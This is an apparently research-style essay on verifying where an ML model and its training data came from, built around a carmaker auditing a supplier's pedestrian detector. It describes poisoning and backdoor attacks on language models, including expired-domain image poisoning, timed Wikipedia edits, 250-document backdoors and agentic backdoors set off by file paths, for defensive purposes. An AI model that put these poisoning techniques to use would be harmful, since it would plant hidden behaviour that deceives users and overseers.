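The simplest independent check is to rebuild the software and compare digests. This works if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source, dependencies, tools, instructions and environment produce bit-for-bit identical output on different machines. If someone else rebuilds the program on their own computers and the digests match, the published program corresponds to the published source, whoever ran the original build.

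A clean rebuild would have exposed the malicious TanStack packages. As SLSA points out, rebuilders don't share the original pipeline's cache, so their output would have differed from the poisoned packages. Rebuilding would have helped less with the Red Hat packages, because the attacker had changed the build instructions, and a rebuilder that followed them could have reproduced the malware.

The carmaker must now trust the rebuilder, unless it rebuilds the program itself. Using two rebuilders helps only if they don't share a weakness, because two that download the same compromised compiler can produce the same compromised program.

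A mismatch is harder to interpret than a match. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) lists innocent causes: compilers insert timestamps, linkers record full file paths, and parallel builds produce output in varying order. One component that behaves in any of these ways is enough to change a build's digest, so a mismatch could result from malware or merely from building at a different time.

### Why training rarely repeats exactly

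Repeating a training run takes about as much computation as the original. That is practical for a detector that trains for 31 hours on eight processors, but not for a very large language model.

Even someone who can afford to repeat the training run will usually get different weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A GPU splits large sums among many small units, and how it splits them can vary with the chip and its software. A tiny difference in the first training step carries over into all the later ones. Two runs that honestly follow the same procedure can therefore produce different weights, whose digests will look unrelated.

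*Verde* (2025) uses refereed delegation, in which several servers run the same job and a referee settles any disagreement without rerunning the whole job. The referee first finds the training step where the servers' results diverge, then narrows the dispute to a single operation within that step, such as one matrix multiplication. In a run of a million steps, a search that halves the range each time needs about 20 comparisons to find the step.

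This works only if the outputs of honest servers match bit for bit, so *Verde* includes RepOps, a library of common machine learning operations that give identical results on different hardware. Running the job on two servers at least doubles the compute required. With RepOps, the total stays below ten times the compute of the original job.

The carmaker now has to trust that at least one server is honest. If the supplier chooses both servers, they can agree on a false answer, so the carmaker should choose at least one. That server will need the images and the training code, which the supplier may not want to share. The supplier must also have used reproducible operations in its original training run, or the servers' result won't match the delivered weights even if everyone was honest.

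### Replaying a sample of the steps

Repeating only parts of the run takes less compute than repeating all of it. In proof-of-learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer saves checkpoints (copies of the training state at intervals) and a verifier replays some of the stretches between them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) classes this as a statistical guarantee, not a cryptographic one. Because rounding differs between hardware, a verifier on other hardware has to accept a replay that ends close to the saved checkpoint. A forged series of checkpoints therefore passes if every replayed stretch ends close enough.

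In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, a method for verifying training data. It relies on a language model temporarily fitting an example unusually well just after training on it, so its checkpoints contain traces of which data it saw and roughly when. Liu and Sharma (2026) found in *Training Witnesses* that this method often fails to detect added data. Traces of the declared examples show that the model saw them, but don't rule out others. If the supplier had secretly added 30,000 web images, a method with this weakness could miss them.

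For every training step, Liu and Sharma's own system stores a digest of the data batch and short fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer's state before and after the step. (The optimizer is the part of the training program that decides how to change the weights.) To fingerprint a weight matrix *θ*, the system multiplies it by a fixed, much narrower matrix *Q* and hashes the product *θQ*. A change that leaves *θQ* the same has to alter many weights at once, which makes it easier to find in other ways. The records form a signed chain, and the system replays a random sample of the steps during training.

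Suppose replay is the only way to catch a false step, and the system replays each step with probability *p*. The chance that *k* false steps all escape is

(1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 1%, a single false step goes undetected 99% of the time, 100 false steps all go undetected 37% of the time, and 500 all go undetected less than 1% of the time. Liu and Sharma report that replaying steps at this rate is almost certain to detect an attack that alters as much data as effective poisoning needs. But their test attacks spread the changes evenly over the run. An attacker who packed the changes into a few steps would be less likely to have any of them replayed.

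The system added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use in its main tests, which included a language model with 2.02 billion parameters. It also lets a verifier check whether a particular example was in the training data, which would help the carmaker confirm that the supplier didn't train on its test images. However, the check finds only exact matches, so it could miss a slightly cropped test image.

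The weak point is the program that signs the chain, because it runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour or modify it undetected. That is a strong assumption about a supplier with plenty of time and a large contract at stake. They also describe a version that relies on cryptographic proofs instead of this assumption, but the low overheads are for the disguised program.

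### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation moves the signing key out of the supplier's reach and into the processor. Kettle, the system that Arko and Asad describe, does this for software builds:

1. The processor starts a confidential virtual machine, which is a simulated computer whose memory it encrypts and protects from other software on the same machine. As each component loads, from the firmware to Kettle itself, the processor updates a running measurement: *M*new = *H*(*M*old ‖ *H*(component)), where ‖ means joining two values end to end. The final value depends on every byte loaded and on the order of loading.
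2. Kettle fetches the source code at an exact commit, along with its dependencies, and stops if any dependency doesn't match the digest the project has listed for it.
3. Kettle runs the build and hashes the output.
4. Kettle writes a provenance statement in the in-toto format. It gives the processor the statement's digest and a one-time number from whoever requested the build.
5. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the digest and the number. The certificate for its key leads back to the chip's maker, AMD or Intel.

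The relying party checks the report's signature and that the measurement belongs to a known Kettle release. It then compares the digest in the report with the provenance statement, and the digests in the statement with the files it received. It doesn't need to repeat the build, so timestamps and file order don't matter.

This supports the claim that a known version of Kettle built these files from these inputs. Each build gets a fresh virtual machine, so a poisoned cache like TanStack's would not carry over from another job. The relying party doesn't have to trust whoever runs the build service, but must trust the chip's maker and firmware, and must know which measurements are genuine. Kettle's virtual machine image is reproducible, so anyone can rebuild it and work out the expected measurement. The method therefore still depends on rebuilding, but only once for each Kettle release.

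Kettle has what looks like a serious gap, because it runs in the same virtual machine as the build steps it reports on. Arko and Asad plan to put a sandbox between them but haven't yet done so, although an earlier design by Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues has one. Until they do, a malicious build step that took over the virtual machine might be able to get the processor to put a genuine signature on a false provenance statement, without extracting the key from the chip.

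*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) applies hardware attestation to machine learning pipelines. Its software hashes every file that enters or leaves a stage, such as data preparation, training or evaluation. The stage runs in a protected environment on an Intel processor. When the stage finishes, the software signs a record of the inputs, outputs and measured environment with a key created inside that environment. Each record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace the weights back through every recorded stage.

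For the detector, this would help with the badly cropped images in the shared cache. Resizing would be a stage with its own record, so the carmaker could see that the training run had used the output of an experimental crop.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas while fine-tuning (further training) two existing models, the language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. Arko and Asad report no timings for Kettle. The main gap in Atlas is that the prototype protects the main processor but not the GPU, where most training takes place. Spoczynski and colleagues say hardware attestation for GPUs is still difficult to integrate.

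Both systems' threat models exclude physical attacks, and researchers have extracted attestation keys from this kind of hardware. Anyone who has such a key can sign a report for a run that never took place. If the supplier, whose honesty is in question, trains on its own servers, it has physical access to the hardware. Hardware attestation gives the carmaker much stronger evidence if the servers belong to a company with no stake in the detector.

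### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. The supplier could use one to prove that it ran the stated training procedure while keeping its images secret. The carmaker would not need to trust a chip maker or a second server.

The supplier first commits to the data and weights by publishing short values that fix them without revealing them. It then has to prove that every arithmetic step was correct. Most of those steps belong to matrix multiplications, and each entry in a matrix product is a sum. The sumcheck method lets a verifier check a sum with 2ⁿ terms in *n* short rounds. In each round, the supplier sends a simple polynomial that should agree with the sum claimed so far. The verifier checks this and replies with a random number, which halves the number of terms left to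 check. After the last round, the verifier needs to check only one value.

If the polynomials have degree at most *d* and the arithmetic uses a number system with |*F*| elements, a false sum passes with probability at most

*n* × *d* / |*F*|

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a number system with about 2²⁵⁴ elements. For a sum of about a billion terms (*n* = 30) and *d* = 2, the chance that a false sum passes is below 1 in 2²⁴⁸.

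Such proofs are fast to check but slow to produce. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a laptop verified the proof for a complete run in about 0.2 seconds. Training is harder to prove than a single prediction because it is long and often random, and each step depends on the state left by the previous one (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). The table combines results from Liao and colleagues with a comparison by Liang, Guo and colleagues in *zkLLMPoT* (2026).

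| System | What it proves | Largest model in the comparison | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT (2023) | Training of a simple statistical model | 1,000 parameters | 10 minutes, plus about an hour for commitments |
| ZKAudit (2024) | One iteration of training | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes |
| Kaizen (2024) | One iteration of training | 10.1 million | 14.7 minutes |
| zkLoRA (2025) | One fine-tuning step on one example, with the original weights frozen | 13 billion | 4.2 minutes, plus 9.2 minutes for commitments |
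| zkLLMPoT (2026) | A test result, with no training steps | 13 billion | 2.2 minutes for the operations covered, plus commitments |

The 13 billion parameters in the last two rows are the size of the whole model, but zkLoRA proves changes only to a small set of added weights while the rest stay fixed. For training that changes all the weights, the largest model in the table has about 10 million parameters.

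Sixteen passes through the detector's 400,000 images, in batches of 64, take 100,000 iterations. At Kaizen's rate, proving them one after another would take 2.8 years. For another system, zkDL, Liu and Sharma cite less than a second per update for 10 million parameters, which would reduce the total to about 28 hours. These systems use different networks, batch sizes and hardware, so neither figure is a forecast for the detector. They do suggest that proving the training of a small network may become practical well before proving that of a large one.

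The proof must also cover the training run that produced the delivered weights. According to Xia and colleagues, the provers they measured first convert models to integers or fixed-point numbers (numbers with a set number of digits after the point). If the supplier trained the detector in floating-point arithmetic and then proved a fixed-point version of the run, the proof would apply to slightly different weights.

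In zkLLMPoT, the trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test examples, and the trainer proves how well those weights perform on them. Despite the method's name, this proves nothing about how training happened. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long training took. Liang and colleagues estimated the proof time of 2.2 minutes by adding up timings for individual operations on synthetic numbers, not by timing a complete proof. They warn against reading such a proof as a guarantee of a model's provenance or safety.

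The carmaker has the weights and can run its own tests, so it doesn't need this proof. It can still use the same order of events, which requires only a hash function. If the supplier sends the digest of its final weights before the carmaker chooses the test images, the supplier can't adjust the detector to suit those images without changing the digest.

### A perfect proof about bad data

Suppose proofs take no effort to produce, and the supplier delivers a flawless proof that *w* = *T*(*D*, *C*, *w*₀, *r*). Now let *D*′ be the same dataset after an annotator has deleted the labels on everyone in a wheelchair, and let *w*′ be the weights from training on it. The statement *w*′ = *T*(*D*′, *C*, *w*₀, *r*) is also true, and the supplier can prove it equally well. The equation holds whatever the quality of the dataset, so a proof of it can't show which detector had the better training data.

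The supplier could also prove that the dataset passes some test *P*(*D*), for example that at least a fifth of the images carry the label "night". ZKAudit supports such checks by letting an auditor ask for the result of a chosen calculation on the data and weights after the supplier has committed to them.

But *P* can use only what is in the files. Suppose a dark shape at the edge of an image is labelled "pedestrian", and a bin bag would have produced the same pixels. The dataset is identical whether the label is right or wrong, so *P*(*D*) must give the same answer in both cases. To find out what the shape was, someone needs evidence from outside the dataset, such as another camera's view of the street.

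### Choosing a check

A pedestrian detector is small enough that the carmaker can choose between methods. For a 31-hour job, refereed training would use between 62 and 310 hours on the same sort of machine, which is practical if the supplier agrees to share its data and use reproducible operations. If the supplier won't share its data, hardware attestation on someone else's servers is probably the best option, although the measurement may not cover the GPU. All of these methods require separate evidence that the data is good.

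| Method | Claim it supports | What the carmaker must still trust | Practical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding software | This program came from this source | The rebuilder and its tools | The build must be exactly repeatable |
| Refereed training | These weights came from this data and code | At least one of the servers | Two to ten times the computing cost, and the servers need the data |
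| Replaying sampled steps | Most recorded steps followed the stated procedure | The program that signs the records on the trainer's machine | A few false steps can escape |
| Hardware attestation | A known program ran on these inputs and produced these outputs | The chip's maker, its firmware, and whoever has physical access | Incomplete coverage of GPUs |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | These weights came from the committed data by the stated procedure | The cryptography, and the translation of the training procedure into a provable form | Very slow to produce for large models |

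## Why authentic data may be neither clean nor representative

Suppose the signatures verify, the provenance statement is true, and a proof shows that the delivered weights came from the delivered images. The carmaker still has no support for the last two claims in the chain, that the data is clean (free of planted samples and serious errors) and that it represents the conditions in which the car will drive. Both claims are often false of ordinary datasets whose files nobody has altered.

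### Poison that arrives before the digest

Many large image datasets exist only as lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy or copyright stop their makers from distributing the images. Each user downloads the images from those addresses, perhaps years after the list was compiled. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an attacker could exploit this delay by buying expired domains and serving new images from the old addresses. For $60, they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets that each list hundreds of millions.

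Digests prevent this attack if the download program checks them. The maintainer publishes a digest of each picture when listing it, and the program discards any picture that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues suggested this, the maintainers of six datasets began publishing digests. Two older datasets of faces already had digests, but most of the popular download scripts for those datasets never checked the digests.

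The check can also discard a lot of data. One dataset began in 2018 with 3.3 million images. By 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, even those that someone had only cropped or resized.

Carlini and colleagues also describe an attack that digests can't stop. Wikipedia publishes a snapshot twice a month, and developers train language models on it. The snapshot program works through the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can usually predict to within about half an hour when it will reach a given article. If the attacker makes a malicious edit just before that time, the snapshot will include it, even if a moderator reverts it an hour later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, leaving aside obstacles such as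 limits on how fast one person can edit.

Anyone who hashes that snapshot gets a correct digest of the poisoned text. The proposed remedy is to hold each snapshot back and apply the moderators' corrections before releasing it. On English Wikipedia, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from about 50% to 90%. The delay helps because it gives people time to read the articles, and a digest is no substitute for that reading.

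The supplier collects images for the pedestrian detector with its own camera vans, so outsiders have few chances to plant images in the dataset. An employee or a labelling contractor could still do so before the supplier signs it. The pretrained network is more exposed to outsiders because its author may have trained it on pictures from the web.

### How much poison it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few planted documents can affect a language model trained on a large dataset. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens (fragments of words). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set that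 were meant to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The trigger in this study was meant to make the model write gibberish.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the backdoor's success. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

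The backdoor was simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They also planted a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German, and it gradually weakened as they continued training on clean text.

Two studies from 2026 look at what happens after that further training, and they disagree about the effect of model size.

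Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the first-stage training text and used only clean data in later stages. The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name. After all the training, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. With much less poison and a rarer trigger, the effect was far weaker but still present. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rate was 1.4%.

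In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a milder behaviour, a preference for one company over its competitor. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and a model eleven times larger kept under 15%. The two studies planted different behaviours and measured them differently, so both trends could be real. It would be rash to assume that larger models are safer or always more vulnerable.

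*ToxScreen* (2026), a study of how to detect poisoned language models, gives another reason not to treat 250 as a universal figure. One of its backdoors, which steered the sentiment of the model's answers, worked in models with 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed completely in those with 7 and 70 billion.

Graf and colleagues also estimated how easily an outsider could get text into a training set by posting comments on websites. They simulated the posting on stored copies of pages, so that no real site was affected. A planted comment has to pass three stages:

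P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

The estimates were 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5%, which multiply to about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training set, which is feasible with automated posting.

None of these experiments involved an image detector, so the carmaker can't assume the same results apply to its own. It should still worry about the number of planted images, not only their percentage. Carlini and colleagues mention attacks on models trained on images and captions that needed to poison only 0.01% of the data, which would be 40 images in a dataset of 400,000.

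### Pedestrians without labels

Most errors in a dataset are not caused by attackers. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) describes a check of part of KITTI, a well-known set of street scenes for research on automated driving. Several people looked again for every visible pedestrian, and at least 18% of pedestrian labels were found to be missing or badly placed.

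A year later, much of the same team checked four widely used datasets, including Cityscapes, another set of street scenes. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), experts searched 500 or 600 images from each dataset for objects without labels, checking both the original labels and the team's own new ones.

| Dataset | Objects missing from the original labels | Objects missing after relabelling |
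|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The KITTI figure needs care because it includes objects in regions that the original annotators had marked "don't care". Many of the missing objects in all four datasets were also small. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose identity was fairly certain, the missing labels equalled 2.4% of the number of original labels in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes. That might be acceptable for testing a detector that is allowed to miss many objects, but such a test set can't establish that a detector misses no more than 1% of pedestrians.

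They also found that better labels changed detectors' scores substantially but mostly didn't change their ranking. Imperfect labels can therefore be good enough for a carmaker choosing between two suppliers, but not for a safety argument, which needs the miss rate itself.

Missing labels tend to make a detector's miss rate look lower than it is. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians appear in the test images and the annotators labelled 900 of them. The detector misses 18 of the 900, so the report gives a miss rate of 2%. The annotators overlooked the other 100 because they are small or half hidden, and the detector misses 30 of them. Its true miss rate is 48 in 1,000, or 4.8%. The scoring program can't count those 30 misses because the test data has no labels for those pedestrians.

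Sometimes there is no agreed right answer for a label. A developer interviewed for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) described uncertainty over whether to label a pedestrian on a scooter as relevant. Two careful annotators could disagree about this on every image. The carmaker has to settle such questions before anyone can count labeling errors.

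### Finding out whether data is clean

Somebody has to look at the content, but checking everything often takes too much labor. In the KITTI pedestrian work, the most careful procedure took about 104 seconds of human work to draw each box and another 125 seconds to confirm what was in it. If the detector's 400,000 images contain two pedestrians each, labeling them all this way would take about 50,000 hours, while a test set with 5,000 pedestrians would take about 320. It therefore makes sense to relabel the whole test set and audit a random sample of the training set.

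An audit should state how large an error rate it could have missed. If reviewers check *n* randomly chosen images and find no errors, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard way of bounding a proportion, is

3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)

*CROWD* (2026), a paper on a collection of dashcam videos, reports a good example of such an audit. A reviewer checked the day-or-night label on 225 segments and found none wrong, which gives an upper bound of 1.7% on the error rate. The paper also breaks down the sample, showing that only five of the segments came from South America at night. For those five alone, the same formula gives an upper bound of 43%. If the carmaker cares most about night images, it has to sample enough of them to get a useful bound for that group alone.

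Sampling is better at finding common mistakes than planted images. To bring the bound on the error rate down to 0.1%, the carmaker's reviewers would have to check about 3,840 images without finding an error. That bound would still allow for 400 bad images in the set of 400,000, ten times the 40 that an attacker might need. A sample of that size has only about a one in three chance of containing any of the 40. Even if it did contain one, a reviewer might miss it, because attackers can make changes too subtle for a person to see.

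Relabelling has its own errors. At least 11 people judged each object for the new labels in the table above, and the process still left between 3.8% and 11.6% of objects without labels. Penquitt and colleagues also found that annotators who see a suggested answer sometimes lean towards accepting it. The effect was clear in Pascal VOC and weak or absent in KITTI. A carmaker that wants an independent check should hide the supplier's labels from the people doing the relabelling.

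Automatic screening takes less human effort, since a program can go through every image. It typically compares the labels with a trained detector's predictions and flags disagreements. Penquitt and colleagues found that even the best of these programs missed up to 66% of the label errors on KITTI pedestrians. The programs are useful for finding errors to fix, but a clean result is weak evidence that few errors remain.

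Screening for deliberate poison has to meet a much higher standard. If an attacker plants 25,000 documents and a filter removes 99% of them, 250 still get through, as many as the simple gibberish backdoor needed. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch almost every planted document. Their most effective documents were also ordinary prose, with little to distinguish them from the rest of the web.

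Stokes and colleagues chose digests over statistical detectors of poisoned data partly because such detectors raise false alarms and miss real attacks. That criticism is fair, but digests can't replace the detectors because they reveal only changes made after the digest is computed.

The carmaker can also test the finished detector. Tests on well-labelled images will show much of the harm done by bad training labels, because the detector will miss pedestrians, but they are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues built scored within one percentage point of clean ones on general benchmarks, and never ran the attacker's command on a standard set of harmless requests. A poisoned pedestrian detector might likewise fail only when someone wears a jacket with a particular logo, and testers can't try every logo, sticker and pattern that could appear on clothing.

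Because of this, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, whatever caused them. Similarly, a car could have, for example, a radar that can trigger the brakes even when the camera's detector finds no one. This would reduce the harm from a backdoor, but it would not give the carmaker any more reason to think the data is clean.

True provenance still helps with all of this work, because the carmaker can use it to decide where to look hardest. Anyone might have planted something in pictures from the web, but very few people had the chance to do so in pictures that went straight from the supplier's vans to its own storage. An auditor with time for 4,000 images should therefore check a larger share of the web pictures than of the van pictures, which is possible only if the provenance statement distinguishes the two correctly.

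### Representative of which roads?

Cleaning a dataset can make it less representative. Annotators disagree most about dark, blurred or crowded scenes, so a supplier that discards every image without a unanimous label will remove difficult scenes along with errors. Strict digest checks on web pictures could have a similar effect by keeping only pictures from sites that rarely change. The carmaker should ask what the supplier discarded as well as how many errors remain.

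A dataset is representative only relative to the conditions in which it will be used. Suppose one company sells cars to commuters in Seville and another sells vans for night deliveries in Oslo. Both buy detectors that the supplier trained and tested on the same images, which might suit Seville but be badly wrong for Oslo. Any calculation on the files alone, including a digest check, a signature check or a proof about the dataset's contents, gives both companies the same result. No such calculation can therefore establish that the images suit the conditions in which either company's customers drive.

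A calculation could combine the files with a description of driving in Oslo, but it would be only as good as that description, which someone has to get by studying Oslo.

Burton expresses this in a condition for acceptable safety. The condition weights each possible input by how probable it is in the operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. If we group the inputs into conditions such as "day" and "night", the miss rate in use is

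*R*use = Σ *p*(*c*) × *m*(*c*)

where *p*(*c*) is the share of use that happens in condition *c*, and *m*(*c*) is the detector's miss rate in that condition. An ordinary test report counts every test image equally, so it gives

*R*test = Σ *q*(*c*) × *m*(*c*)

where *q*(*c*) is the share of test images in condition *c*. The two results agree if the shares match, or if the detector does equally well in all conditions. Otherwise they agree only by luck.

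### The night-driving calculation

Suppose night images make up 2% of the detector's test data, while 25% of driving happens at night. For simplicity, assume each image shows one pedestrian and drivers meet pedestrians at the same rate by day and by night. The detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 12% at night.

| Condition | Miss rate | Share of test | Contribution to test result | Share of use | Contribution in use |
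|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1% | 98% | 0.98% | 75% | 0.75% |
| Night | 12% | 2% | 0.24% | 25% | 3.00% |
| Total | | | **1.22%** | | **3.75%** |

If the carmaker allows a miss rate of up to 2%, the detector passes the test but exceeds that limit on the road. For every 10,000 pedestrians, the carmaker would expect 122 misses based on the report, but there will be 375. Every signature still verifies because the images are the ones the supplier signed. The labels can all be correct, and the provenance statement can list the correct time for every picture. The reported miss rate of 1.22% is also correct for that set of images.

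Someone who knows the shares of use can correct the calculation by reweighting the separate day and night results with the shares in the table's fifth column. A report that gives only the overall figure doesn't allow this, so the carmaker should insist on results for each condition.

Reweighting also shows how little evidence the test provides about night driving. If the test has 5,000 images, only 100 were taken at night, and the detector missed 12 of the people in them. The 95% Wilson interval for 12 misses in 100 is about 7% to 20%. If the daytime miss rate is exactly 1%, the overall miss rate in use could be anywhere from 2.5% to 5.7%. If 1,250 of the images had been taken at night, with the same 12% missed, the range would be 3.3% to 4.2%.

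Even that range holds only if the night images are a fair sample of nights. If the supplier took all of them on well-lit boulevards, then 12% is the miss rate for well-lit boulevards, and the rate on unlit country roads could be far higher. The carmaker can split "night" into lit and unlit roads, then split each of those by weather, but it will soon have more conditions than images. Burton accepts that nobody can perfectly characterise how inputs are distributed in something as complex as automated driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. The carmaker has to argue that its approximation is close enough for the claim it makes.

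The mix of scenes in a dataset should sometimes differ from the mix in use. Burton wants test inputs that represent the operating domain and can also expose failures, which is a reason to include more rare and difficult scenes than drivers usually meet. A test set that is half night images would be fine for the detector if the carmaker reweights the results. Similarly, if night scenes are harder for the detector to learn, the supplier may do well to collect more of them for training than their 25% share of use.

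### What place, time and sensor can contribute

The supplier's provenance statement could record where and when it took each picture, and with which camera. If those fields are true, the carmaker can use them in a coverage analysis, which compares the dataset with the conditions of use:

1. List the conditions that matter, such as light, weather, type of road and how much of a person is visible.
2. Estimate how often drivers will meet each one, from evidence such as traffic surveys or records from cars already on the road.
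3. Count the images in each condition.
4. Measure the detector's miss rate in each condition, with its margin of error.
5. Collect more images where there are too few, or narrow the conditions in which the detector may be used.

The provenance fields help mainly with step 3, and even there someone has to interpret them. A picture taken in Lyon at seven in the evening shows daylight in June and darkness in December, which means the time is evidence about light only when combined with the date and place. No combination of these fields shows whether the road was wet, so someone must look at the pictures or match them with weather records.

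Counting one field at a time can also hide gaps. A dataset might have a quarter of its images taken at night and a fifth in rain, matching the conditions in use, yet contain no image of a rainy night. The carmaker should therefore count combinations, at least those it has reason to think are dangerous.

The sensor field matters because the supplier's cameras may differ from the carmaker's. If the supplier's vans had cameras mounted two metres up and the cars will have them behind the windscreen, a child behind a parked car may be visible in the training pictures but hidden from the car's camera. A correct record of the van's camera lets the carmaker notice the difference, but the carmaker would need to test with the car's own camera to learn how much it matters.

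Descriptive fields can be wrong even when nobody has a reason to lie. In September 2026, *CROWD* checked the population figures for the places in its dataset and corrected 484 of them. Most of the wrong figures belonged to another place with the same name, or to a whole district instead of one town. A count of videos from small towns based on those figures would have been wrong.

### When the conditions change

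Data that was representative when the carmaker bought it can stop being so even if the data itself stays the same. The company might start selling in Norway, where winter days are short, a city might allow electric scooters on its pavements, or a delivery firm might buy a thousand of the cars and drive them mostly after dark. In the night-driving example, if the night share rises from 25% to 40%, the miss rate in use rises from 3.75% to 5.4% with the same detector and the same signed data.

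*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* quotes one developer who warned about older datasets becoming outdated or inconsistent, and another who complained that most datasets capture sunny conditions. Signatures on datasets with these problems would still be valid.

The carmaker therefore needs its own triggers for rechecking coverage. It can record the assumed shares of use in the safety argument, next to the description of driving conditions, and compare them each year with data from its cars. It can also decide in advance which events require a new coverage analysis, such as entering a new country, changing the camera, or finding that night driving has risen above 30% of use.

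## Self-attestation and third-party attestation

Someone has to inspect images and records to find out whether data is clean or representative, and the carmaker has to rely on that person's report. The supplier can do the inspection and sign the result itself, the carmaker can send its own engineers, or either can hire an outside auditor. Their reports can all arrive in the same format, with equally valid signatures. The transparency logs that Birkholz and colleagues designed are likewise open to both an artifact's owner and independent reviewers. The carmaker therefore needs to know what sort of party signed. The usual advice to prefer an independent party is only partly right.

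### First, second and third parties

The standard vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard on demonstrating that a product, process or claim meets stated requirements. It classifies checks by who performs them:

- A first-party check is the work of whoever provides the object, such as a supplier auditing its own labels.
- A second-party check is the work of someone with a user interest in the object, such as the carmaker that is buying the detector.
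- A third-party check is the work of someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

Attestations can also be first-party, second-party or third-party. The standard uses the narrower of the two official meanings described earlier, a statement that requirements have been met. It calls first-party attestation a declaration and, as Gaia-X's *Certification* records, most third-party attestation certification. It has no name for second-party attestation. According to a note to the definition, reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, such a statement provides no legal guarantee by itself. Here, self-attestation means any signed statement a party makes about its own work.

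If a supplier hires an outside consultant who works on its behalf and under its control, ISO/IEC still counts the consultant's check as first-party. A check by an inspector who works for the carmaker in the same way is second-party.

The classification also depends on the object being attested. The labelling firm is a separate company from the supplier, but it is a first party when it vouches for the labels because it provides them. The carmaker is a second party when it checks the detector, but it provides the car, so its safety argument for the car is a self-attestation.

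In this vocabulary, independence means freedom from another party's control or authority, and impartiality means objectivity about the outcome, including freedom from conflicts of interest. An audit firm may be independent of a supplier and still have a conflict of interest because it hopes the supplier will hire it again. The definition of a third party requires independence but sets no condition on who pays.

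### Four points of comparison

The carmaker can compare possible signers by what each one saw for itself, what it knows, what it would gain from a favourable statement, and what it would lose if someone found the statement false.

| Who attests | What it saw | What it knows | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier | Most of the work | How the data came about, including what it threw away | The sale | The customer, and possibly damages or a fine |
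| The carmaker's engineers | The delivered files, and whatever the contract lets them visit | Where and how customers drive | A launch on schedule | Recalls, lawsuits and reputation |
| An auditor whom the supplier hired to read its documents | The documents | How such projects tend to go wrong | The fee, and probably next year's fee | Its reputation, if anybody repeats the work |
| An auditor whom somebody else assigned, with access to images and logs | A sample of the images and logs | How such projects tend to go wrong | The same fee whatever it finds | Future assignments, if somebody checks a share of its work |

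"Third-party attestation" on a delivery note could refer to the work of either auditor in the table, since both can be third parties under the standard. They can also have the same expertise, but one of them can discover that the supplier's documents are wrong and has little reason to hide it.

Access to the evidence and the expertise to interpret it can also belong to different people. An auditor with an accounting background could read every labelling log without realising that the annotators had rushed the crowded scenes. An experienced annotator would notice, but only if given access to the logs.

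### What the supplier can tell the carmaker

Much of what the carmaker wants to know about happened in the supplier's offices with no outsider present. Perhaps a van's camera was out of focus for two weeks in November, or an engineer deleted 60,000 blurred night pictures because they were slow to label. An auditor who arrived the following June wouldn't know to ask about such events, so the carmaker would never learn of them if it accepted only outsiders' statements.

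Some self-attestations are believable because they hurt the party that makes them. A supplier that says "We have almost no pictures taken in snow" could lose a customer in Norway, and it has no obvious reason to make this up. The carmaker should therefore ask for a signed list of known weaknesses, though it would learn very little from an empty one.

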